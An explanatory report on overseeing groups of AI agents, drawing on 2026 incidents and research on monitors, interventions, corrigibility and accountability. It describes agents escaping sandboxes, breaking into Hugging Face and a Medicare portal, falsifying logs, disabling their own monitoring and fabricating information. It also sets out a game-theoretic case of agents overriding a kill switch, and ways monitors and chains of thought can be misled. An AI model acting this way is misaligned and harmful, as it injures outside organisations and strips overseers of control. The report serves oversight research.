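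However, when OpenAI reviewed past runs, it used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident will tend to do well on that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a different one. A fairer test would use a version of the monitor from before July, or an incident its developers had never seen.

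False alarms are the other gap. The agents left nearly 19 million other entries in the part of the service that held the board. Wijk and colleagues judged that over 90% of a sample of these related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. In these tests, a useful monitor would have had to pick out the few signs that agents were working together or leaving their sandbox, rather than page someone about every sign of cheating.

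OpenAI and the outside investigators also seem to disagree about whether the records were reliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify command records affected the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, although all the cases they saw were small tests. Both statements can be true only if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. If they use the same one, a monitor that checks only actions could have missed some of what the agents did.

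Chains of thought may mislead monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions there.

Even if both of OpenAI's claims are right, they concern only detection. A page to on-call staff on 9 July would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had then stopped the agents. Twelve days earlier, on-call staff had looked into a similar warning and let the run continue.

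### Thirty minutes to notice and thirty to decide

OpenAI's new rules address both detection and response. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published on 18 August, it describes the following sequence:

1. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity continuously and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
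2. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events.
3. If they find something concerning, the system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
5. Unless those teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

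This monitoring is now mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It covers all tool use by the more capable Astra models. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve security and extend the monitoring.

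The most important change is that a run with a severe alert now stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. The staff who investigated on 27 June had established that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run if the system had rated the activity as severe.

If OpenAI had followed the rule on 19 July and used the full hour, it would also have paused the agents by 13:03, about four and a half hours earlier than it did and before they read the 956 secrets. This comparison assumes that the rule covers the alert, but the alert came from a security tool and the new deadlines apply to the chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI says it is developing a wider set of triggers, including security signals and unauthorised coordination between agents.

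An hour is short by human standards, and the attack on Hugging Face took days. But the clock starts only when the monitoring system has noticed something:

time to pause = time until the monitor notices + up to 30 minutes to alert + up to 30 minutes to decide

If detection takes a day, the deadlines for responding make little difference. Even an hour is enough for a discovery to spread through a group of agents that exchanges over a thousand messages in three hours.

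Proving within 30 minutes that an alert is false may also be very hard. Many of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were millions of tokens long, and their investigation took six days and about $400,000 of computing. If staff apply the rule strictly, they will stop many harmless runs, which is safer but creates pressure to dismiss alerts quickly, especially when a pause delays an expensive experiment. OpenAI has promised to specify who has the authority to stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

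OpenAI presented the new rules as aims, and neither of its August announcements includes results. Later reporting is mostly about disclosure. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described these as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for raising safety issues. Such a process might have helped with the late May sighting, which came from people rather than an automated alert.

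In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI took months to discover and disclose two more incidents that it rated as critical. These incidents probably began before the paging rules, which were only two months old, so they are weak evidence of whether the rules work. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that agents had also weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring, on which the new deadlines depend, while carrying out tasks. To judge the rules, outsiders would need to know how many pages OpenAI's staff receive, how many are false and how long it takes to pause a run.

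### What carries over to deployed agents

This internal evaluation can't show how often deployed agents would behave this way. The agents ran without the classifiers, standard instructions and Auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. The main model was an unreleased prototype trained for persistence and collaboration. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, on tasks that may have had no solution.

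In OpenAI's follow-up tests, running ExploitGym with the software and instructions from its products could reduce the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. This result is also preliminary, but if it holds, most deployed agents would never try to compromise such systems.

If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 1,000 to ten. Ten could still be a problem, since a single agent started the main message board in July. They would be much less dangerous if they couldn't reach the other agents, so keeping agents separate matters even when each of them is fairly safe.

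One team noticed something that another team needed to know, on-call staff treated a real warning as acceptable, and the company repaired a fault and restarted its agents before it understood what they had been doing. These human mistakes had little to do with the reduced safeguards, and any company that runs many agents on shared systems could make them.

Most such companies would also have less to work with than OpenAI, which had trained the models, launched every agent, ran the service they misused and could read their reasoning. Even so, OpenAI linked the agents' activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. The staff contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating a break-in by an attacker it had not identified.

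## Whether intervening on agents stops the group

A correct warning helps only if the overseer can act on it effectively. OpenAI shut down the service its agents were misusing in July 2026, but agents were running a new message board within days. Whether an intervention stops a group depends on how quickly it takes effect, how many agents it reaches and whether anyone can still undo what has happened.

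### Seven ways to intervene

An overseer can act on a single agent, on every agent at once, or on the results of what agents have done:

| Intervention | Speed | Reach | Can the overseer reverse it? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting one agent | When the agent reads the message | One agent | Yes, with another message | The agent may misunderstand or ignore it |
| Refusing an action | Immediate, if software holds the action first | Every agent behind the same check | Yes, by approving it later | Delays to harmless actions |
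| Removing permissions | From the agent's next action | One agent, and its workers if the removal extends to them | Yes | The agent also loses legitimate uses of the tool |
| Isolating an agent | From its next message or action | One agent | Mostly, but its information goes out of date | Other agents lose its work |
| Limiting rates | Immediate | Every agent behind the limit | Yes | Useful work slows down too |
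| Halting the whole system | Fast, if one switch controls every agent | Every agent on that switch | Partly, since interrupted work may not resume cleanly | All work stops |
| Rollback | Slow, because it starts after the action | Everything the action affected | Only by repeating the action | Refunds, fees and repair work |

A circuit breaker is a halt that software triggers automatically when some measure crosses a limit.

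In the earlier example, four purchasing agents share a budget of $25,000 and each wants to spend $9,000. If the orders arrive one at a time, a monitor might flag the third before it goes out, when the company has spent $18,000. A message to the third agent might persuade it to spend only the remaining $7,000. But the fourth agent would not have received the message, and its order would take the total to $34,000.

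Refusing the third order works slightly better, but the fourth would still bring the total to $27,000 unless the same check covers it. If the company removes the third agent's permission to buy, that agent could ask the fourth to place the order. Isolating the third agent prevents this, but the fourth can still place its own $9,000 order. To stay within budget, the company has to check every order against the shared total or halt all purchases. A halt would also delay urgent purchases, such as a replacement for a broken server.

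A limit of one order an hour across the group would not prevent the overspend either, because the fourth order would still arrive three hours after the first. But it would make four simultaneous orders arrive one at a time, so each could be checked against a running total.

Software can also do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines six kinds of interruption: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. For the third order, the software could narrow the agent's spending limit to $7,000, modify the order to fit, or defer it until next month's budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to match the intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

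### When the supplier has already shipped

Stopping an order is cheapest before it leaves the company's systems. After that, someone has to compensate for the order. Suppose all four orders went out at once, for a total of $36,000. Cancelling one would leave $27,000, which is still too much, so the company has to undo two. If nothing has shipped, it can cancel both and bring the total down to $18,000.

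If three suppliers have already shipped, the company can cancel one order but has to return another. With a 15% restocking fee, the return costs $1,350 and the final bill is $19,350. If the suppliers don't accept returns, the company pays $27,000 and is still $2,000 over budget.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* handles this with the saga pattern, an established method in database software. It breaks a long job into steps and pairs each with a step that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensating step. The architecture therefore classifies actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind.

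Rollback is harder when several agents work at once. By the time the company cancels an order for desks, another agent may have hired people to assemble them. Undoing one agent's action can then require undoing another's. The proposed architecture would detect such conflicts but has no specified way to resolve them.

Agents can also work in ways that leave more time for correction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends preferring drafts, dry runs and staged execution. If the purchasing agents saved their orders as drafts until five o'clock, the company could add them up before any supplier received one.

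If orders are easy to roll back and suppliers bear the cost of cancellations, the buyer has less reason to monitor its agents, and suppliers will find it harder to predict demand.

### Graduated containment in MI9

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause harm. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, warn that a trading agent stopped partway through may leave positions unhedged, meaning that the bank holds a risk which the agent's next trade would have offset. Their framework, developed in Barclays' model risk team, therefore restricts agents in stages. It has six components:

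- A risk index rates each agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it remembers and carries over between sessions). Agents with higher scores get closer monitoring.
- A common event format records reasoning, actions and messages from different agent software.
- Continuous authorisation checks an agent's permissions again when its goals change.
- Sequence rules check the order and timing of events. One example requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds.
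- Drift detection compares an agent's behaviour with how it usually behaves when pursuing the same goal.
- Graduated containment chooses how strongly to intervene.

The containment component has four levels:

1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent may finish its current task but cannot make new plans until someone has reviewed it.
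3. The agent loses some of its tools or gets safer versions, such as read-only access.
4. The agent moves to a simulated environment, where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

MI9 shuts an agent down only if these measures fail. The right level depends on what the agent is about to do. At the second level, a purchasing agent could still place a $9,000 order as part of its current task. At the fourth level, it could not spend anything, but it might tell other agents that the goods were on their way. Unless the company also blocked its messages, those agents could act as if the purchase had gone through.

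MI9 partly accounts for groups. When it restricts an agent, it can extend the restriction to that agent's workers, so the agent can't avoid it by delegating. However, its sequence rules follow each agent separately, so four purchases by different agents would pass if each complied on its own. Wang and colleagues describe joint containment for violations that no single agent could detect, but their tests provide little evidence about it, because none of the attack types they list for their scenarios involves a failure of coordination between agents.

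The tests used 1,033 synthetic scenarios from fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. Its average score for the share of attempted violations stopped was 0.578, compared with 0.116 and 0.020 for the alternatives. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, so the figures are weak evidence about live agents. Even in this simulation, though, detecting a violation was much easier than stopping it in time.

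### Deciding when there is enough evidence

Intervening at the first odd step interrupts a lot of useful work, but waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical rule for deciding when to intervene. The rule accumulates evidence much like the multiplying score that Rose and colleagues suggest for detecting collusion, but it also learns from past runs which signs to count.

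The rule starts with simple yes-or-no checks, such as whether a tool call failed or the agent repeated an earlier action. A search program combines them into a monitor that fires often in runs that went on to fail and less often in runs that succeeded. During a new run, an evidence score starts at 1 and changes after every step:

new score = old score × e^(λX) / (1 − p + p × e^λ)

Here X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 otherwise, p is a reference firing rate, and λ controls how much each step counts. The overseer intervenes when the score reaches 1/α, where α is part of the error budget. An α of 1% gives a threshold of 100.

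In the experiment, p was 0.78 and λ was about 0.328, so each step multiplied the score by about 1.065 if the monitor fired and by about 0.77 if it didn't. Even if the monitor fired on every step, the score would take 73 steps to reach 100. One step without firing would cancel the increase from about four steps with firing.

The error budget limits false interventions, meaning interventions in runs that needed no help. It is the sum of α and the share of such runs in which the monitor's expected firing rate rises above the reference. If that share is 2% and α is 1%, the chance of a false intervention is at most 3% over the whole run, however often the monitor checks. Raising α to 5% lowers the threshold to 20, so the overseer can intervene sooner, but the limit on false interventions rises to 7%.

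Because the monitor is learned from a limited sample, the full guarantee also allows for a small chance that the sample was misleading. A similar result limits missed failures if the monitor fires often enough in runs that need help. Chen and colleagues had the proofs checked by computer, so the practical question is whether their two main assumptions hold:

- Exchangeability means that a new successful run must resemble past successful runs closely enough that it could have been any one of them. The same must be true of failed runs.
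- Stability means that replacing some of the training runs must not greatly change how the learned monitor behaves.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a small coding model, using 180 runs to train the monitor and 120 to evaluate it. The rule stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and three of the 22 that would have succeeded. This saved 34% of the tokens but reduced the number of completed tasks from 22 to 19. With so few successful runs, the true rate of false interventions could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. About 91% of the stops were correct, but stopping runs at random would have been correct about 82% of the time.

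These runs all involved single agents, and the guarantee weakens when agents work in groups. Four agents, each with a 3% limit, could together have up to a 12% chance of at least one false intervention. If a single false intervention halted the whole group, the company would need a much stricter limit for each agent. Reducing α would not be enough, because the other 2% of each agent's limit would still add up to 8%.

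Exchangeability may also fail, because stopping one agent changes what the others do, and their later behaviour may no longer resemble the training runs. A rule that needs at least 73 steps can stop an agent that is going round in circles, but it is too slow to stop a purchasing agent from overspending in one step.

### Holding one action and continuing the rest

A pause delays less work if it holds only the doubtful action and whatever depends on it. While a manager decides whether to approve an order for desks, for example, the agent can keep comparing chair prices but can't book delivery of the desks. The software should check that booking again before it goes ahead.

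To do this, the software needs a graph of the task that lists which earlier results each step requires. It also has to hold an action without stopping the agent's other work. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves all the details of the held action and notifies the agent that approval is pending. The agent works on something else until it receives the decision.

If the manager refuses, the software has to handle the steps that depended on the order. *Omni-IO Skills* (2026) cancels the steps still waiting for a failed one and lets independent branches continue. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), steps that depend on a cancelled one proceed by default, with a marker in place of the missing result, unless the coordinating agent changes the graph. Proceeding may suit a search that can do without one source, but here it could mean booking a delivery for desks that have not been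 ordered.

Approval can cause problems too, because circumstances may change while the action waits. Suppose the manager approves a $9,000 order when $16,000 remains in the budget. Before the software sends it, another agent spends $9,000, leaving $7,000. Saving the exact order prevents the agent from altering it, but doesn't prevent the order from exceeding the budget. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore compares the approval with the current state of the case just before the action runs.

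Software can also lose an approval. In one test from *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), a person approved two cancellations in a single reply, and only one went through. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models tested. No approvals were lost when they came in separate replies. An overseer trying to undo several purchases at once could therefore wrongly believe that all the cancellations had gone through.

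In a task graph of the purchasing example, the fourth agent's order doesn't depend on the third's, because it needs none of the third agent's results. Holding only the third order would therefore let the fourth go through and break the budget. The graph has to include shared resources as well as shared information, and somebody has to know about those resources in advance.

### Corrigible alone but not together

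Some interventions rely on agents being corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible as a group.

Their work extends the off-switch game, a model from 2017 in which an agent can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent is uncertain whether its action would help or harm, but the person knows. Waiting is useful because the person can stop a harmful action. Agrawal and colleagues define two properties:

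- An agent is individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off.
- A group is corrigible if it is stable for everyone to wait, and if in every stable outcome each agent finds waiting at least as good as the alternatives. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

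In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager has a kill switch. An agent can launch its campaign and override the switch, wait for the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with considerable uncertainty about both. The table shows the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first:

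| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. The same is true of agent 2, so both are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 does better by launching too (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). If it waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so the only stable outcome is that both override the manager.

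The mathematics shows why. Under the model's assumptions, an agent waits if the size of the benefit or loss it expects from acting is no more than the variance of its estimate (a measure of uncertainty) divided by 2β, where β measures how error-prone the manager is. In the example β is 1, and the variance for each campaign is also 1:

agent 2 is off: 0.48 is below 1/2 = 0.5, so agent 1 waits

agent 2 launches: 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 is above 0.32/2 = 0.16, so agent 1 launches

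In the second case, agent 1 considers only the difference its own launch would make. The shared budget reduces the uncertainty about that difference much more than it reduces the expected benefit.

If the values of the two campaigns added together, the other agent's choice would not affect this calculation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility then guarantees group corrigibility, for any number of agents. But the guarantee can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. An agent that expects 0.4 from acting would wait, but a bonus of 0.15 for acting together would raise this to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5. The values of purchases from a shared budget don't add together either, because the value of one order depends on how much of the budget the other orders have used.

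The result depends on the manager's mistakes, because neither agent could gain by launching without approval if the manager always chose the best available option. In the example, the manager chooses the better of two options only 73% of the time when they differ by one unit of value. If this rose to about 92%, agent 1 would wait even if agent 2 launched. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) had earlier found that an agent in a two-player game has no reason to consult a person who always picks the worse option. These results are another reason not to overload reviewers. However, they concern idealised agents that calculate expected values, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models.

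The result also depends on the agents being able to override the switch. If software blocks any campaign from launching without the manager's approval, the agents cannot act alone. The result is therefore a stronger objection to relying on agents' willingness to wait than to enforcing the wait in software.

The model also assumes one overseer and agents that choose at the same time, don't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. Communication could help the agents agree to wait, or let them mislead each other. Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler example in an earlier version of the paper, with two countries' cyber-defence agents. Each agent receives 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, and both outcomes are stable. If each could be sure that the other would wait, neither would have a reason to act first.

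### Whether the group carries on

The optimistic view that a company running all the agents can simply switch them off is largely right. A central halt works whether or not the agents are corrigible. Heng's team of agents never exceeded its limit of 20 commands once software enforced the count.

Stopping agents doesn't necessarily stop the work they were doing. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent took over another's notes and kept handing out assignments, so stopping the original agent early might have changed little. An overseer who stops only part of a group therefore also has to remove the shared notes and credentials that let the rest continue, while keeping a copy for the investigation.

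Anderson further argues that repeatedly shutting down misbehaving groups favours those with the most persistent goals, so the survivors may be harder to detect and stop. The July incident is weak evidence for this because the attack came from runs that OpenAI started after clearing the first message board, and new agents facing the same impossible tasks could have repeated the behaviour without any selection.

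Training agents to resist bad influences may also make them harder to correct. Anderson warns that agents trained to withstand exploitation by other agents may hold more firmly to their current goals. OpenAI's plan to make models distrust unauthorised instructions therefore needs a reliable way for agents to recognise authorised instructions.

Successfully stopping an agent can still leave work half done. If an agent stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, its replacement may pay again. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) notes that cancelling a model partway through its output requires complex, unstandardised procedures for handling partial results and side effects. The paper's design avoids the problem by leaving out a feature that would start several attempts and cancel the rest once one succeeded.

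Trading halts in financial markets are a partial model for a circuit breaker on agents. An exchange can halt trading because the orders pass through it, and a company's purchasing ledger can do the same for the company's agents if every order has to go through it. If the agents buy directly from dozens of separate websites, one website can refuse their orders, but they can still buy from the others. A halt also doesn't remove the risks that traders already hold, which is the problem Wang and colleagues describe for a trading agent stopped midway.

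## Which actors can see the problem and have the power to act

A company can halt all its purchasing agents because it owns both the agents and the ledger their orders pass through. When a retailer's agent orders 500 chairs from a manufacturer's agent instead of 50, no one has that much control. At least six parties might notice the mistake or stop the order, but each lacks some of the information, some of the authority or a good reason to step in:

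| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop | What it gains by acting | What it loses by acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The request, the agent's summaries and the result | Their own agent | Avoids a bad purchase or a leak | Time, and the convenience of not checking |
| Deployer | Its own agents' actions, and the messages they exchange with others | All of its own agents | Avoids losses and liability | Speed, and sometimes profits made at others' expense |
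| Developer | Everything in its own tests, and some of what passes through its service | Training, release and often a customer's access | Protects its reputation | Research time, computing costs and some customers |
| Counterparty or platform | Whatever reaches its own systems, from every visitor | A transaction, or access to its systems | Less fraud and repair work | Sales, and some honest customers |
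| Cloud or network provider | Accounts, traffic and computing use, but rarely their purpose | Machines, accounts and connections | Less abuse of its network | Revenue, and complaints about wrongful cut-offs |
| Government | Little until somebody reports a problem | Products and companies, but rarely an action in progress | Public safety and trust | Money, staff and perhaps investment |

In the chair order, the retailer's purchasing manager could spot the mistake but may never see the order. The manufacturer sees it but would be happy to sell 500 chairs. If both agents run through the same developer's service, that developer processes both sides of the conversation, but it doesn't know how many chairs the retailer needs and may be barred by contract from combining two customers' records.

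Developers know their models better than anyone else. For this reason, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends cooperating closely with developers. But knowing a model doesn't mean knowing how customers' agents affect one another. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't see or stop the copies that other people run.

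A cloud or network provider has strong powers but little information. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could have their own block of internet addresses or separate routing. A provider could then slow or cut off agents' traffic without affecting other traffic, but it still couldn't tell a mistaken order from a correct one.

### One organisation, shared rules or nobody in charge

How much these actors can do also depends on which rules the agents share. In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, whatever its technical ability. It can also enter one by accident. For example, a company may think it governs everything about its customer service agent, but a customer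 could send an assistant agent that the company doesn't govern to ask for a refund.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. One example is the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Its agents run on several companies' models and share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a second agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a convincing name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

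AI Digest could apply every relevant control itself. It could label each shared file with its creator and source, check shared facts against outside evidence, or remove an agent, as it eventually did with o3 after months of similar fabrications. Using models from different companies had not prevented the error. AI Digest's complete authority over the agents had not prevented it either, because people knew the list was false well before one of them ended the search.

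In the second tier, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. One failure in this tier is price matching, as in Anthropic's pricing game, where sellers kept prices up without exchanging messages. Each seller could read its own agent's reasoning and perhaps find the strategy, but it has little reason to look because it profits from the high prices that buyers pay. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to make monitoring a condition of selling there. The marketplace can also watch prices across all the sellers and automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together.

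The marketplace may have mixed incentives, since it could earn more when prices are high if it takes a percentage of each sale. Relying on each company to restrain its agents would probably be worse. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents draw on a shared resource, a company whose agents hold back soon loses out to companies whose agents don't.

Shared rules also help with mistakes that one company can't undo alone. In another of the report's examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have made the agent check again before committing, but once the deal is done, the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period in the marketplace's rules would have given the buyer time to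 cancel.

In the third tier, agents meet on the open internet and nobody governs the whole. Many of them may use the same tool from a public registry, such as one that compares products. If an attacker tampers with that tool, its answers can carry harmful instructions to agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. The controls are in different hands:

- The tool's publisher can sign each release, so that agents can check where it came from.
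- The registry's operator can vet tools and withdraw a compromised one.
- Each deployer can make its agents treat the tool's answers as untrusted.

None of these parties can require the others to act, and nobody can require every agent to identify itself. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

A deployer can give its agent few tools and a narrow task, so that a hostile counterparty can't achieve much. If it needs a more capable agent, it can restrict that agent to systems whose identity standards it trusts, but those systems cover only the companies that choose to join.

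### Who noticed first in 2026

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how long a problem can take to reach the people who can act on it. In June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to reconstruct what followed.

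The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later:

54 days to document + 29 days to report + 9 days inside government = 92 days

OpenAI may have found the breach somewhat before 12 August, which would make the first delay shorter and the second longer.

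Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring so staff can immediately stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

The second delay was a failure to report. When OpenAI did write, it sent the email at 2:42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. PM&C judged both the timing and the method inadequate. OpenAI apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

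The government caused the third delay. PM&C found that official procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one.

Services Australia controlled the portal and could have fixed the weakness if it had known about it. The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

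Anthropic found its own incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked others. It found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they included a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

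Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. In some, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

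Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported a July case in which Claude sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which limited the harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

In August UK AISI, an outside tester, reported the clearest of these cases that involved a group, in which instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs. UK AISI could stop the instances because it ran the tests, while Anthropic could change the model. In September Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts itself.

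| Incident | Did several agents interact? | Did it happen in a test? | Who found or reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | No, one agent | Yes, in internal training and evaluation | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | None reported | Yes | Anthropic |
| False tip to police | No, one agent | In evaluations or internal use | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 instances | Yes | Yes | UK AISI |

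Most of these incidents were discovered because one organisation held all the transcripts and could search them afterwards. Even then, finding a problem could take months. Similar problems between different companies' agents could go unnoticed for longer, because each company would hold only part of the record. This is an inference, since none of these incidents involved different companies' agents interacting in ordinary use.

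### Whether companies will pay for enough oversight

Companies have good reason to provide some oversight, since customers are more likely to use agents they can trust. Chan and colleagues question whether the market will supply enough, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how much would be enough. They compare this to social media, where many users might like a setting that shows them less sensational content. The major platforms haven't offered one, and doing so could reduce their advertising revenue. An AI company might hesitate to let users restrict an agent's purchases or the advertisements it views if the company earns money from them. The company could also save money by using a weaker monitor.

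A more general problem is that whoever pays for oversight doesn't receive all the benefit. Suppose a monitor costs a retailer $20,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of harm, of which $10,000 would fall on the retailer and the rest on its suppliers and customers. Buying the monitor would leave the retailer $10,000 worse off, although everyone together would be $30,000 better off. If the law made the retailer pay for all the harm, buying the monitor would leave it $30,000 better off.

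This remedy works less well when several companies' agents cause the harm together. If three companies each had to pay a third of the $50,000, or about $16,700, none would spend $20,000 on its own for a monitor, even if one monitor could prevent all the harm. They could share the cost, but only after recognising that they had a common problem.

Markets will therefore probably supply some kinds of oversight much better than others. A company has a strong reason to keep its purchasing agents within budget, but much less reason to stop its pricing agent from matching competitors' prices. Concern for reputation helps, but in 2026 it prompted companies to act late. Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI added monitoring only after the Medicare breach. PM&C concludes that because the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, regulation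 should create equally strong incentives for safety.

### Who should carry the duty

Developers can correct a model's fault for every customer at once, which is one argument for placing the duty on them. In the Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents, the developer was also running the agents, so there was no separate deployer to share the responsibility.

Australia may create a criminal offence for AI developers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations, including one to consider reforming criminal law. A suggested "failure to prevent" offence would apply when a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

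When harm comes from an interaction, it is hard to say what steps would be reasonable. A developer can test its model with copies of itself and with some competitors' models, but it can't test every agent its customers might deal with or every system an agent might reach. When the inquiry asked Kwon whether an OpenAI model could breach Australian water, gas or oil facilities, he said it would depend on the security of the company involved. Counterparties therefore have good reason to protect themselves, but this doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

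One argument for placing duties on deployers is that they choose an agent's tools, spending limits and counterparties, which can matter as much as the model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. With newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, Claude did much better at Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

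A deployer often knows little about the model it uses. For example, a retailer may not know that a model sometimes misreads quantities, while the model's developer can't know that this retailer would never need 500 chairs. The EU's AI Act divides duties among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what each of these knows, and that requiring providers to disclose more doesn't solve the problem of responsibility spread across many parties.

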